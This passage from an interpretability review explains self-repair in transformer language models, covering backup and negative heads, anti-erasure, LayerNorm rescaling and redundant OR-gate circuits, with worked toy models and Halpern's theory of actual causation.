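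Their accounting also separates sources of recovery that the compensatory effect adds together. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the net response of the other heads and the MLPs. Most of the rest came from the final normalisation, which McGrath and colleagues' formula leaves out.

### Whether anything reacts to the damage

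If late MLPs always oppose the top token, "repair" is an odd word for what happens when they have less to oppose. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this holds for self-repair in general. They had four language models judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for about half of the verdict. They then moved those neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much other small units contributed at each step.

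Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 changed in a nearly straight line, and 52 of those moved against the signal. A unit that responds only after a failure should instead stay level at first and then rise, roughly like the self-repair function in the toy model. The slope of each line seems to be a fixed property of the model, and an ablation only moves the unit to another point on its line. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved the same way.

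These results are evidence against a switch that detects damage, at least on these tasks, but they don't rule out backup heads. A head's contribution could rise linearly from 0.1 in the intact model to 0.55 with half of the primary component's signal gone and 1.0 with all of it gone. A researcher who removed the primary component would then still find a head that the intact model hardly uses.

There is also evidence that layers oppose each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on ordinary text in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. This effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, whereas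 the erasing MLPs are in late layers, so the mechanism is probably different. Still, the result suggests that constant opposition between layers is a normal part of how many transformers work.

### Self-repair without dropout

DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without any form of dropout, including forms that skip whole layers, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues write that they disprove the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, but that claim is a little strong. Dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and the Chinchilla experiment used a different task and removed whole layers instead of single heads.

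The Pythia results narrow that gap. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) note in *Copy Suppression* that the Pythia models were also trained without dropout. The three smallest in the table above fully made up for the loss on IOI itself, so even near-complete compensation on the original task does not require dropout.

It is still unclear whether dropout makes self-repair stronger. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression, the behaviour of GPT-2's negative heads, also occurs in Pythia, but in a weaker form. Pythia also uses separate vectors for reading and scoring tokens, while GPT-2 uses one set for both, so dropout may not explain the difference. Evidence from neighbouring layers suggests that dropout may have the opposite effect. Patrawala and colleagues found no reversal in two families, GPT-2 and Phi, and suggest that the dropout in their designs may be the reason.

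The Hydra effect is puzzling in a model trained without dropout. Nobody removes a layer in normal use, so the ability to compensate for a missing one looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that updates during training might occasionally break components, in which case training would favour networks that can manage without them. They call this "natural dropout", stress that it is a conjecture, and give no measurements of how often updates break anything. They also mention an alternative that others have suggested, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

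Natural dropout may not be needed to explain erasure, because erasure can be useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that negative head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident and improves its predictions on ordinary text. The head suppresses less when there is less copying to suppress, as happens when the copying heads are ablated. Natural dropout, if it happens at all, would then be needed only to explain why other attention layers take over.

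### What ablating whole layers cannot show

The layer-level measurement sums the outputs of all the heads in a layer. When layer 20 contributes more, the increase could come from one head or from ten, and from different heads on different prompts. McGrath and colleagues list as open questions which heads are responsible, what those heads detect in the residual stream, and how common the effect is outside Counterfact. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) later studied the last question.

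Layer 20 may also restore more than the logit. The ablated layer may have supplied information that later layers use, and McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether layer 20 supplies that information too. They measured ablations only at the last token position, so they did not test for redundancy in the earlier steps, where the model processes the subject of the prompt.

The division into attention and MLPs does not cleanly separate takeover from erasure either. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both backup name movers and negative head 10.7. If the layer 9 name movers were removed, layer 10 as a whole would show a single increase that looks like the Hydra effect but comes partly from reduced suppression. When McDougall and colleagues measured the later heads one by one, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

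The two kinds of head also respond to different signals. When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the correct name's score, so that later heads could not read it. Most backup heads hardly changed, so they must depend mainly on some other part of that output, which the experiment did not identify.

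## Self-repair of single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs on text that wasn't chosen for a particular task. They ablated single attention heads, one at a time, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using text from the Pile, Pythia's training data. Most experiments on the Pythia and GPT-2 models covered a million tokens. They found self-repair in every family, but it was incomplete and erratic, and some of it came from the arithmetic of the output step.

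### Measuring repair one head at a time

The measure is the logit of the correct next token, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A head's direct effect is its contribution to this number. Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated passage, let the rest of the model recompute, and calculated

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own contribution. Output from an unrelated passage usually contributes almost nothing, so ΔDE is roughly the original contribution with its sign reversed. For a head that contributed 0.5 logits, the possibilities look like this:

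| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components do worse without the head |
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |

Rushing and Nanda call the case in the top row downstream breakage and do not study it further.

Most heads contribute little on most tokens, so an average over all text would mostly cover cases with nothing to repair. Each head's self-repair was therefore averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, although the amount varied a lot between heads in the same layer.

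In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. Each Pythia layer runs its heads and MLP in parallel, so no other head or MLP could respond to a change in a last-layer head, which leaves only the final normalisation.

The definition covers only direct effects. If a head's function is to supply information to later heads, this measure can't show whether anything else supplies that information after the ablation.

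### Large differences between tokens

McGrath and colleagues found that compensation restored a fairly steady 70% of the loss at the middle layers of their model, but Rushing and Nanda found no constant fraction for single heads. They picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, from much less than the head's direct effect to more than it. When self-repair exceeded the direct effect, removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

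Heads 23.1 and 20.14 showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. That is unsurprising for a head that contributes little, but 20.14 contributes substantially on some tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that other components may almost fully make up for its loss. They had expected cleaner results from single heads than from whole layers, but did not get them. Some of the scatter may come from the method, since substituting output from an unrelated passage can itself disturb later layers.

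Rushing and Nanda are fairly unconcerned about self-repair misleading a search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and a very important head still stands out even when self-repair hides a good part of its effect. This argument is weaker for borderline heads, because the amount of self-repair differs between them. It also fails when repair is nearly complete, as it was for the three name movers on IOI.

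### Rescaling by the final normalisation

If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, the final normalisation divides by a smaller number, so every remaining contribution grows even if no head or MLP changes its output.

This example uses a stream with only two coordinates and ignores the constants in the normalisation. The intact stream is (4, 3), which has length 5, and one head wrote (1.75, 0) of it. The stored vector is (10, 0) for the correct token and (0, 5) for a wrong one, so their logits are 10 · 4/5 = 8 and 5 · 3/5 = 3. Removing the head leaves (2.25, 3), which has length 3.75.

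| Run | Divisor | Correct logit | Wrong logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Head removed, old divisor | 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Head removed, new divisor | 3.75 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The head contributed 3.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 2.0 because rescaling restores 1.5, or 43%. Rescaling also raises the wrong token's logit, so it restores only 0.5 of the 3.5 lost from the margin between the two, or 14%. Because rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, it can increase the correct token's lead if the remaining components still rank it first, but it can't change which token ranks first.

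If S is the size of the stream before the ablation and S′ its size afterwards, the general formula for a head with nothing after it is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

The first term amplifies the original logit, and the second is the head's lost contribution, also amplified. In the example they are 2.67 and −4.67. A real head is a much smaller part of the stream, but the full logit is usually large compared with any one head's contribution, so small changes in the stream's size matter. If S/S′ is only 1.02, a gap of 10 logits between two tokens grows by 0.2.

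Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream because components that support the same token tend to write in similar directions. Removing one shortens their sum, and replacing its output with output from an unrelated passage is unlikely to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributes most. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

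They estimated the normalisation's overall share of self-repair by adding up the changes in later heads and MLPs at the original scale and attributing the rest to the normalisation. Their summary gives this share as possibly 30% of self-repair, but the calculation in their appendix gives 30% of the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributed 1.0 logit and the total repair was 0.6, of which the normalisation supplied 0.3. The normalisation then restored 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the repair.

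They also clipped the percentage for each token to between 0 and 100 before averaging, because the raw values were too extreme to interpret. Clipping can make noise look like an effect. If the unclipped figure were −50% on half of the tokens and +50% on the other half, the average would be zero, but the clipped average would be 25%. They say the 30% is better as evidence that the mechanism exists than as a measurement of its size.

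Results on other tasks suggest that normalisation plays a smaller role. In the GPT-2 XL experiment by Gupta and colleagues, it supplied at most about 14% of the recovery. Ahmad and colleagues attributed no more than 4.5% of the responses they checked to it, but they replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream. They accept that rescaling does occur when a signal is deleted.

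Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every normalisation layer from the GPT-2 models with a small drop in prediction quality. These models now allow a cleaner test, because rescaling cannot occur in them and any self-repair must come from heads and MLPs.

### MLP neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda use the term anti-erasure for cases where an ablation removes what a later component was erasing, so the erasure stops too. For example, if a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later MLP neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues had seen this in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible.

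One experiment ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M and identified, for each token, the neuron in the last MLP that did most to restore the correct token's logit. This neuron usually lowered that logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The last MLP as a whole mostly raised the correct token's logit on the same examples, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have missed the neuron's negative contribution.

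A few neurons can account for much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, whose final MLP has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, the most helpful neuron in that layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They also observed informally that a handful of neurons often accounted for most of the layer's self-repair.

The handful of neurons that help most with the repair differs between prompts. For head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each of these neurons may suppress a particular group of related words, so the text determines which ones are active. A researcher therefore can't compile one short list of erasing neurons for a head and account for them in every later experiment.

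The ranking overstates the importance of the top few neurons, however, because it selects the neurons that changed most in the helpful direction on each token, after the fact. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons hardly change, while the other 40% mostly make small changes that largely cancel. The top neurons' contributions can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair. In Llama-7B, only the most helpful neuron typically had a negative contribution in the intact model, so anti-erasure may not explain what the others do.

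Ahmad and colleagues traced one such neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B during their true-or-false task. In the intact model, the neuron lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 1.4 logits on true statements and 0.7 on false ones. When they set the main neurons' signal to a neutral value, this opposition fell to 0.3 and 0.1 logits, as estimated from the fitted line. When they reversed the signal, the neuron supported the correct verdict by about half a logit. It was still opposing the main neurons, which now favoured the wrong verdict, so it only looked like a backup.

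The model's weights also partly predict these responses. The more closely a later unit's input weights matched the direction in which a main neuron writes, the more strongly the unit tended to respond, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This is consistent with a connection that the model learned during training.

### Copy suppression

The best understood case of this kind is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text and found that it mostly does one thing, which they call copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", the process is:

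1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, here "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to that word.
3. It lowers the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights implement the last two steps for almost any word. In a simplified calculation with one predicted word at a time, the head attended most strongly to that word for 96% of the vocabulary. For 85% of the vocabulary, the word it attended to was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything except copy suppression from the head's output, the head kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions.

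On IOI, the predicted word is "Mary". Without the name movers, the earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 attends to the name less and suppresses it less.

McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the margin before and after removing the name movers. The combined change of the two negative heads was 39% of the sum of all the changes, which gives their share of the self-repair. In the intact model, these two heads' behaviour on IOI depends almost entirely on the name movers, so copy suppression accounts for nearly all of this share.

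Ahmad and colleagues found an even larger role for 10.7. They gradually moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 towards the values for the other name and fitted a line to each later head's response. The slope for 10.7 was seven times the next largest and about two-thirds of the total for the ten heads. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because they measured total effects, which can overlap, and did not delete anything. But in both experiments, the head with the largest response was already active.

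The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once 10.7 has lowered a word's logit, the word is predicted less strongly and 11.10 has less to suppress, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. Ahmad and colleagues also found that 11.10 depends on 10.7. The response of 11.10 to the name movers was weak and nonlinear until they also moved 10.7 towards its value for the other name. The response then became linear, with a slope nearly four times as large. Losing a suppressing head can evidently trigger self-repair too, in this case because another head restores the suppression.

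### Repair without a second circuit

These mechanisms account for a good deal of self-repair without the model having a second way to do the task. Rescaling multiplies whatever remains after the ablation. Erasing neurons and copy-suppressing heads are already part of the intact computation, and they do less after the ablation. The survival of a behaviour after an ablation therefore isn't enough alone to show that the model contains a second circuit for it.

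In the anti-erasure example, the head and the neuron belong to one circuit with a net output of 0.3 logits. An explanation that includes only the head overstates this output by 0.7 logits. The neuron should be added to the original circuit as a component that opposes the head, not treated as a backup, because it opposes the head even when the model is intact.

Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but the rescaling result made them doubt this. An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no real input would produce, and they think many cases of self-repair may be uninteresting consequences of this.

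The backup heads on IOI are the main candidates for a separate circuit. The negative heads account for 39% of the measured repair, and other heads account for the remaining 61%, including backups that raise the correct name's logit after ablation. But a backup could use the same signal from the S-inhibition heads as the name movers do. It would then replace only the last step of the circuit and share all the earlier ones.

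### Why training might produce self-repair

Wang and colleagues proposed dropout as the cause of self-repair, but self-repair also occurs in models trained without it. McGrath and colleagues suggested a "natural dropout" instead, which is still a conjecture. Neither explanation is needed to account for rescaling, which follows from a normalisation built into the architecture, or for anti-erasure, if the suppression is useful in itself.

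McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative reasons why negative heads might form:

- **Overconfidence.** Negative heads may form to hedge the model's predictions. Removing 10.7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident overall to slightly underconfident.
- **Naive copying.** A word that has occurred once is more likely to occur again, so early heads may learn to copy too readily, and later heads may learn to correct this.
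- **Shared vectors.** GPT-2's shared vectors for reading and scoring tokens bias it towards repeating the current token. A negative head could cancel this bias.

Pythia doesn't have shared vectors, so they can't explain its weaker copy suppression. The other two reasons could both be true. The calibration result shows what the head does now, but the head could have formed to correct copying, with calibration as a by-product.

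Patrawala and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism between neighbouring layers, which they call propose-and-reject. One layer would write several candidate features, and the next would remove those that don't fit the context. They varied how much of the previous layer's output the next layer received and measured its response. Doubling that output made the next layer's output oppose it more. Removing it sometimes made the next layer write in the missing output's direction, most clearly in early layers. This looks like self-repair in the middle of the network, but they caution that extreme changes put the model in unnatural states and that they haven't tested propose-and-reject itself.

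### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda favor the iterative inference hypothesis, though they call it speculative. On this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer tends to reduce the draft's remaining error. Several heads in different layers can perform the same function. When an early head performs it, the head's output also contains a signal that suppresses the later ones. If the early head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head performs the function instead, so self-repair doesn't require a special mechanism for handling damage.

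Rushing and Nanda offer three pieces of evidence. Intermediate layers already contain rough versions of the final prediction, as earlier studies had found. On general text, the IOI backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. The backup heads also started to copy names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This shows that something written to the residual stream between that point and the backup heads normally stops them from doing so. The experiment doesn't identify what stops them, because it removes the effect of everything written in between, not just a signal that the name has been copied.

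For some heads, they also added the head's own output to the stream it reads, ran the model again and compared the direct effects. The more of its own output head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium received, the less it contributed. A "job done" signal would explain this, but so would weights that happen to make the head oppose its own output. Other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis does not obviously predict.

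The backups may be responding to whether some name has been copied, rather than to which one. McDougall and colleagues' experiment suggests this, since most backups hardly reacted when the correct name's direction was removed from the name movers' output. If so, Ahmad and colleagues' IOI experiment would miss part of the effect. They moved the name movers' outputs from one name towards the other, which preserves anything the two outputs have in common, including a signal that a name has been copied. Backups 10.1 and 10.6, which resemble name movers, showed no measurable response. Those two heads may not read the name movers' output at all, but the result is only weak evidence against them taking over when the name movers are actually missing.

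There is also evidence that the hypothesis doesn't hold in general. Rushing and Nanda report, again informally, that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. Circuits with several dependent steps, such as the one for IOI, are also hard to spread over layers that each make a small improvement. Rushing and Nanda conclude that many heads may not work iteratively.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that skipping a layer in the second half of a model has little influence on what later layers compute and barely affects predictions for later tokens. This is consistent with late layers each adjusting the current prediction. But if late layers hardly affect one another, there is also less room for one layer's output to keep a later layer from doing the same job.

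### Experiments that vary training

The accounts make different predictions about training:

| Account | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Dropout | Self-repair increases with the dropout rate |
| Natural dropout | Self-repair increases when training updates break components more often |
| Useful suppression | Suppressing heads form as copying heads do, with or without dropout |
| Iterative inference | Self-repair is common for jobs that one head can do alone, and rare for jobs with several dependent steps |

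No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle the matter, but the closest ones narrow down when the behaviour arises. Patrawala and colleagues examined saved checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open model, and found that neighbouring layers did not yet consistently oppose each other 5% of the way through training. The opposition had appeared by 21% and kept getting stronger. Training therefore produces it, not the architecture alone, but following one training run can't show which feature of training is responsible.

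Ahmad and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions and found the same responses in both. In one pair, the later units restored about a quarter of the lost verdict in the base model and around a tenth in the tuned model. Pretraining is evidently enough to produce these responses, and further training can change how much they restore.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) varies the architecture instead, in models that make predictions from tables of data. Later layers usually made up for the drop in performance caused by skipping a middle or late layer, but damage to early layers mostly remained. A small model that applied one layer repeatedly did about as well as a model with six separate layers, and better than a model that applied a single layer once. Repeated refinement by the same layer can therefore be enough for these tasks, as iterative inference would suggest,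 but this may not apply to language.

Researchers could test the dropout account directly by training several copies of one language model that differ only in dropout rate, then ablating comparable heads in each. They would need to measure backup heads and weaker suppression separately, because dropout might increase repair by backup heads and reduce repair from weaker suppression, leaving total self-repair almost unchanged.

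## Two parallel routes that behave like an OR gate

When a model has two working routes to the same answer, either one can pass the usual tests for a circuit. Wang and colleagues introduced their completeness test with a hypothetical model in which two identical circuits with no parts in common run side by side. The model succeeds if either circuit does, like an OR gate. Both circuits are active in that example, but a model can respond to ablation in the same way even if one route is idle until the other fails.

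### Two models with the same ablation results

Two routes, A and B, contribute to an output margin, and ablating a route sets its output to zero. In the saturating model, each route always writes 3, and the output step caps their sum at 3. In the standby model, A writes 3, B writes 3 only if A's output is zero, and the margin is their sum.

| | Saturating model | Standby model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact outputs of A and B | 3 and 3 | 3 and 0 |
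| Margin, intact | 3 | 3 |
| Margin without A | 3 | 3 |
| Margin without B | 3 | 3 |
| Margin without both | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect of ablating A | 0 | −3 |
| Direct effect of ablating B | 0 | 0 |

(A transformer's logits are sums, so in a real model a later component such as an MLP would have to do the capping.)

The four margins are the same in both models, so a researcher who only switches routes off and reads the output can't tell the models apart. In each model, ablating either route alone leaves the margin unchanged and ablating both removes it, a pattern known as an interaction. Either measuring A's direct effect or reading what B writes in the intact model is enough to distinguish them.

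Heimersheim and Nanda point out that real backups usually replace only part of a loss, so ablating the primary component still has a measurable effect. But ablating the backup, B, in the intact standby model changes nothing, however strong B's effect would be without A.

### How a circuit made only of backups passes

Testing B alone for faithfulness means ablating A, which makes B start writing in the standby model. B therefore gets a perfect score of 3, although it does nothing in the intact model.

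An automatic search can find this circuit. Suppose it deletes components one at a time and makes each deletion permanent if the output is preserved. If it deletes A first, the margin stays at 3, so the deletion is permanent. B is now active, and deleting it would reduce the margin to 0, so the search keeps B. If it started with B, it would keep A instead. If someone had already found A, a search penalty for overlap with that earlier circuit would favour B.

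A crude real example is the circuit for IOI made up of all of GPT-2 small except its three name movers. It scores better on faithfulness than the 26-head circuit, although it lacks the heads that contribute most to the answer. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes the most important heads, though nobody would propose a circuit this large as an explanation.

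The completeness test rejects B alone because the model keeps a margin of 3 without B, and it rejects A alone for the same reason. The narrower version of the test, which only removes the whole circuit at once, also rejects each of them alone. In both models, only A and B together pass.

Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, describe a similar toy model. Node A performs one sub-task, and either B or C can perform a second, but B normally inhibits C. A circuit containing only A and C is faithful and minimal, and fails only completeness. They note that completeness requires a circuit to include every backup, and call this a design decision with arguments on both sides. As with IOI, including the backups mainly helps predict what the model does after damage.

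A variation on the faithfulness test holds the circuit's components at their intact outputs while ablating the rest. This separates the two routes in the standby model, where B writes 0 and fails while A still scores 3. In the saturating model, both routes still pass. However, the test only adds up what the components write directly to the output, so it can't test the earlier steps of a circuit.

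### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify connections by how a circuit responds when they are missing. They consider a receiver, which is a component that affects the output, and the senders that feed into it. Chen and colleagues define three patterns:

- **AND:** the receiver needs all its senders, and losing any one nearly eliminates its effect.
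- **OR:** the receiver keeps its effect as long as one sender remains.
- **ADDER:** the senders' contributions add up, so each loss reduces the receiver's effect.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can implement an AND, OR or ADDER gate. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER gate, where one head outputs 1.5. If x is the sum of the two outputs, the AND gate computes ReLU(x − 1), the OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and the ADDER gate computes ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

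| Gate | Both heads active | One head active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

This OR gate is the saturating model with a cap of 1.

The table also explains why noising and denoising can give different results. Noising starts with both heads active and corrupts one, which changes the output for AND and ADDER gates but not for OR gates. Denoising starts with both heads inactive and restores one, which changes the output for OR and ADDER gates but not for AND gates.

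Heimersheim and Nanda had described the AND and OR cases earlier. They say that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore that behaviour. In their invented example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't restore the prediction while "Peace" is still corrupted.

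Most automatic searches use noising, so they tend to miss OR gates. How much they miss depends on the method:

- **ACDC** deletes connections one at a time if the output barely changes. It keeps one sender of an OR gate, and the order of the search decides which.
- **Edge Pruning** learns which connections to keep. It also finds one sender, which depends on the starting values.
- **EAP** uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all the others are intact. It finds none of the senders.

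Heimersheim and Nanda give backup heads as an example of an OR structure, and the standby model responds to ablation like an OR gate. But denoising would not reveal its backup, because it inserts activations from the normal run, where B was silent. If neither route has the information it needs in the corrupted run, the margin starts at 0. Inserting A's output restores it to 3, while inserting B's output does nothing.

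Testing connections instead of whole components changes the result for A but not for B. If noising cuts only A's connection to the output, B still receives A's signal and stays inactive, so the margin falls to 0. Noising and denoising both find A's connection but miss B's, which makes A's connection look like part of an ADDER gate.

### The smallest faithful and complete circuits

Chen and colleagues use these definitions to work out which connections the smallest circuits need. A faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. A circuit needs every OR and ADDER connection, but only one from each AND gate, to pass the narrower completeness test they use.

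Suppose the output is the sum of an AND gate with senders 1 and 2 and an OR gate with senders 3 and 4. The smallest faithful circuits are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, while the smallest complete ones are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Only the full set of four senders is both faithful and complete.

Each OR gate with two senders doubles the number of possible circuits, because a search can keep either sender. Ten such gates allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 faithful circuits of the same minimum size.

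These circuits need not be very different, because they all share the AND and ADDER connections. If a third of all connections belong to two-sender OR gates, even the two most different circuits have an overlap of 0.67. Li and Subramani found far less overlap between the circuits from two search methods, although they counted components instead of connections. The overlap could be lower in Wang and colleagues' example, where the OR gate joins two long routes, because dropping one sender also makes everything that leads to it unnecessary.

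### Combining noising and denoising in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues recover all three kinds of gate by running both noising and denoising and combining the results. A connection that only noising finds counts as AND, one that only denoising finds counts as OR, and one that both find counts as ADDER. The two searches must keep about the same number of connections, because if the noising circuit is much larger, for instance, many ADDER connections are misclassified as AND.

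They applied this to GPT-2 small on three tasks: IOI, completing a range of years, and choosing a reflexive pronoun that agrees with the subject. The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 connections.

They first checked the labels on IOI by removing one or two connections to the same receiver. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this is weak confirmation, because a connection is labeled OR only if noising has already missed it.

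Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as the theory predicts. The difference was largest for EAP. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, except with EAP, where the combined circuit was more faithful. Chen and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to demonstrate a practical advantage over existing methods.

The most relevant result for multiple circuits is that circuits varied less between runs with the combined method than with noising alone. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. On IOI, with 1,000 connections per circuit, switching from noising to the combined method reduced the average disagreement by about 90 connections for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. This fits the idea that noising selects arbitrarily among connections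 at OR gates, since EAP finds no OR connections and its disagreement fell the least. The Edge Pruning figure is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues trained its noising and denoising versions separately and averaged them, which may itself reduce random variation.

The measured share of OR gates depends on the method as well as the model. ACDC, which keeps every connection above a threshold, found the three types almost equally common, so about a third of the connections were OR. EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer, because they favour connections with large individual effects and OR connections contribute little individually.

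Redundancy may also be much rarer on other tasks. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search in four models for circuits that represent whether something is alive. After the circuit found in each model was removed, the same search found almost nothing that could do the task. This does not exclude a backup spread over many more connections.

On IOI, the OR connections to a receiver came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding the same S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions. The three name movers combined at the output in an ADDER gate, and none of the OR gates that Chen and colleagues describe joins a name mover to a backup. Under the standby model, we would expect this from a method that works on connections.

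Chen and colleagues hope the labels will help people modify models. If one task uses a connection that another task needs removed, the connection can be removed without disrupting the first task as long as it is only one of several OR senders for that task. *CLUE* (2025) applies the same gates to unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge from a model, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses them to study further training.

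### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long distinguished the situations in these two models. The simplest test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither throw was a cause. This is overdetermination, and the saturating model is an example.

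If Suzy's rock arrives first, the bottle is already broken when Billy's gets there. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, so the test again identifies no cause, although Suzy clearly broke it. This is called preemption, and it also occurs in the standby model.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research inherits the weakness of the simple test. A philosophical paper, *Representation in large language models* (2025), gives a similar warning. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. That label fits a later attention layer that takes over, but not the MLPs that only oppose the answer less.

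In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that support the same answer usually add to each other's effect, so each one is detectable. Chen and colleagues' OR connections are now a candidate for such a case. Denoising inserts activations from the normal run, so if inserting one restores the output, that connection was already carrying a usable signal in the normal run.

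Mueller expects preemption to be easier to find than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate the components they already know and look for new ones. With overdetermination, there may be no known component to start from, so they would have to search over sets of components. Mueller also writes that a simple ablation reveals the active cause in preemption. If the backup is perfect, the ablation reveals that cause only through its direct effect, because its total effect is zero.

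Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. In the standby model, this would reveal B, which ordinary denoising misses. More varied prompts would also help, because a neuron for geographical terms and one for political terms might look redundant on questions about countries but not on other questions.

Mueller thinks it is not acceptable to miss a few redundant components, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The omissions would then be systematic.

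### Actual causes and the two routes

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a definition that handles preemption. A factor X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. For some set of other variables, which may be empty, holding them at their actual values and changing X prevents the outcome.
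3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X can be a combination of factors, in which case each factor is part of a cause. In the bottle example, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because the bottle shatters without it no matter what we hold at its actual value.

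Suppose the outcome is a margin of at least 3. In the standby model, B's actual output is 0. If we hold B there and silence A, the margin falls to 0, so A is a cause and B is not part of one. In the saturating model, B's actual output is 3, so we can only hold it at 3, and silencing A then changes nothing. Neither route alone is a cause, but the two together are. Halpern reaches the same conclusion about two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river where 50 is enough to kill the fish.

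| Proposed circuit | Faithful in both models | Complete in both models | Halpern, saturating | Halpern, standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
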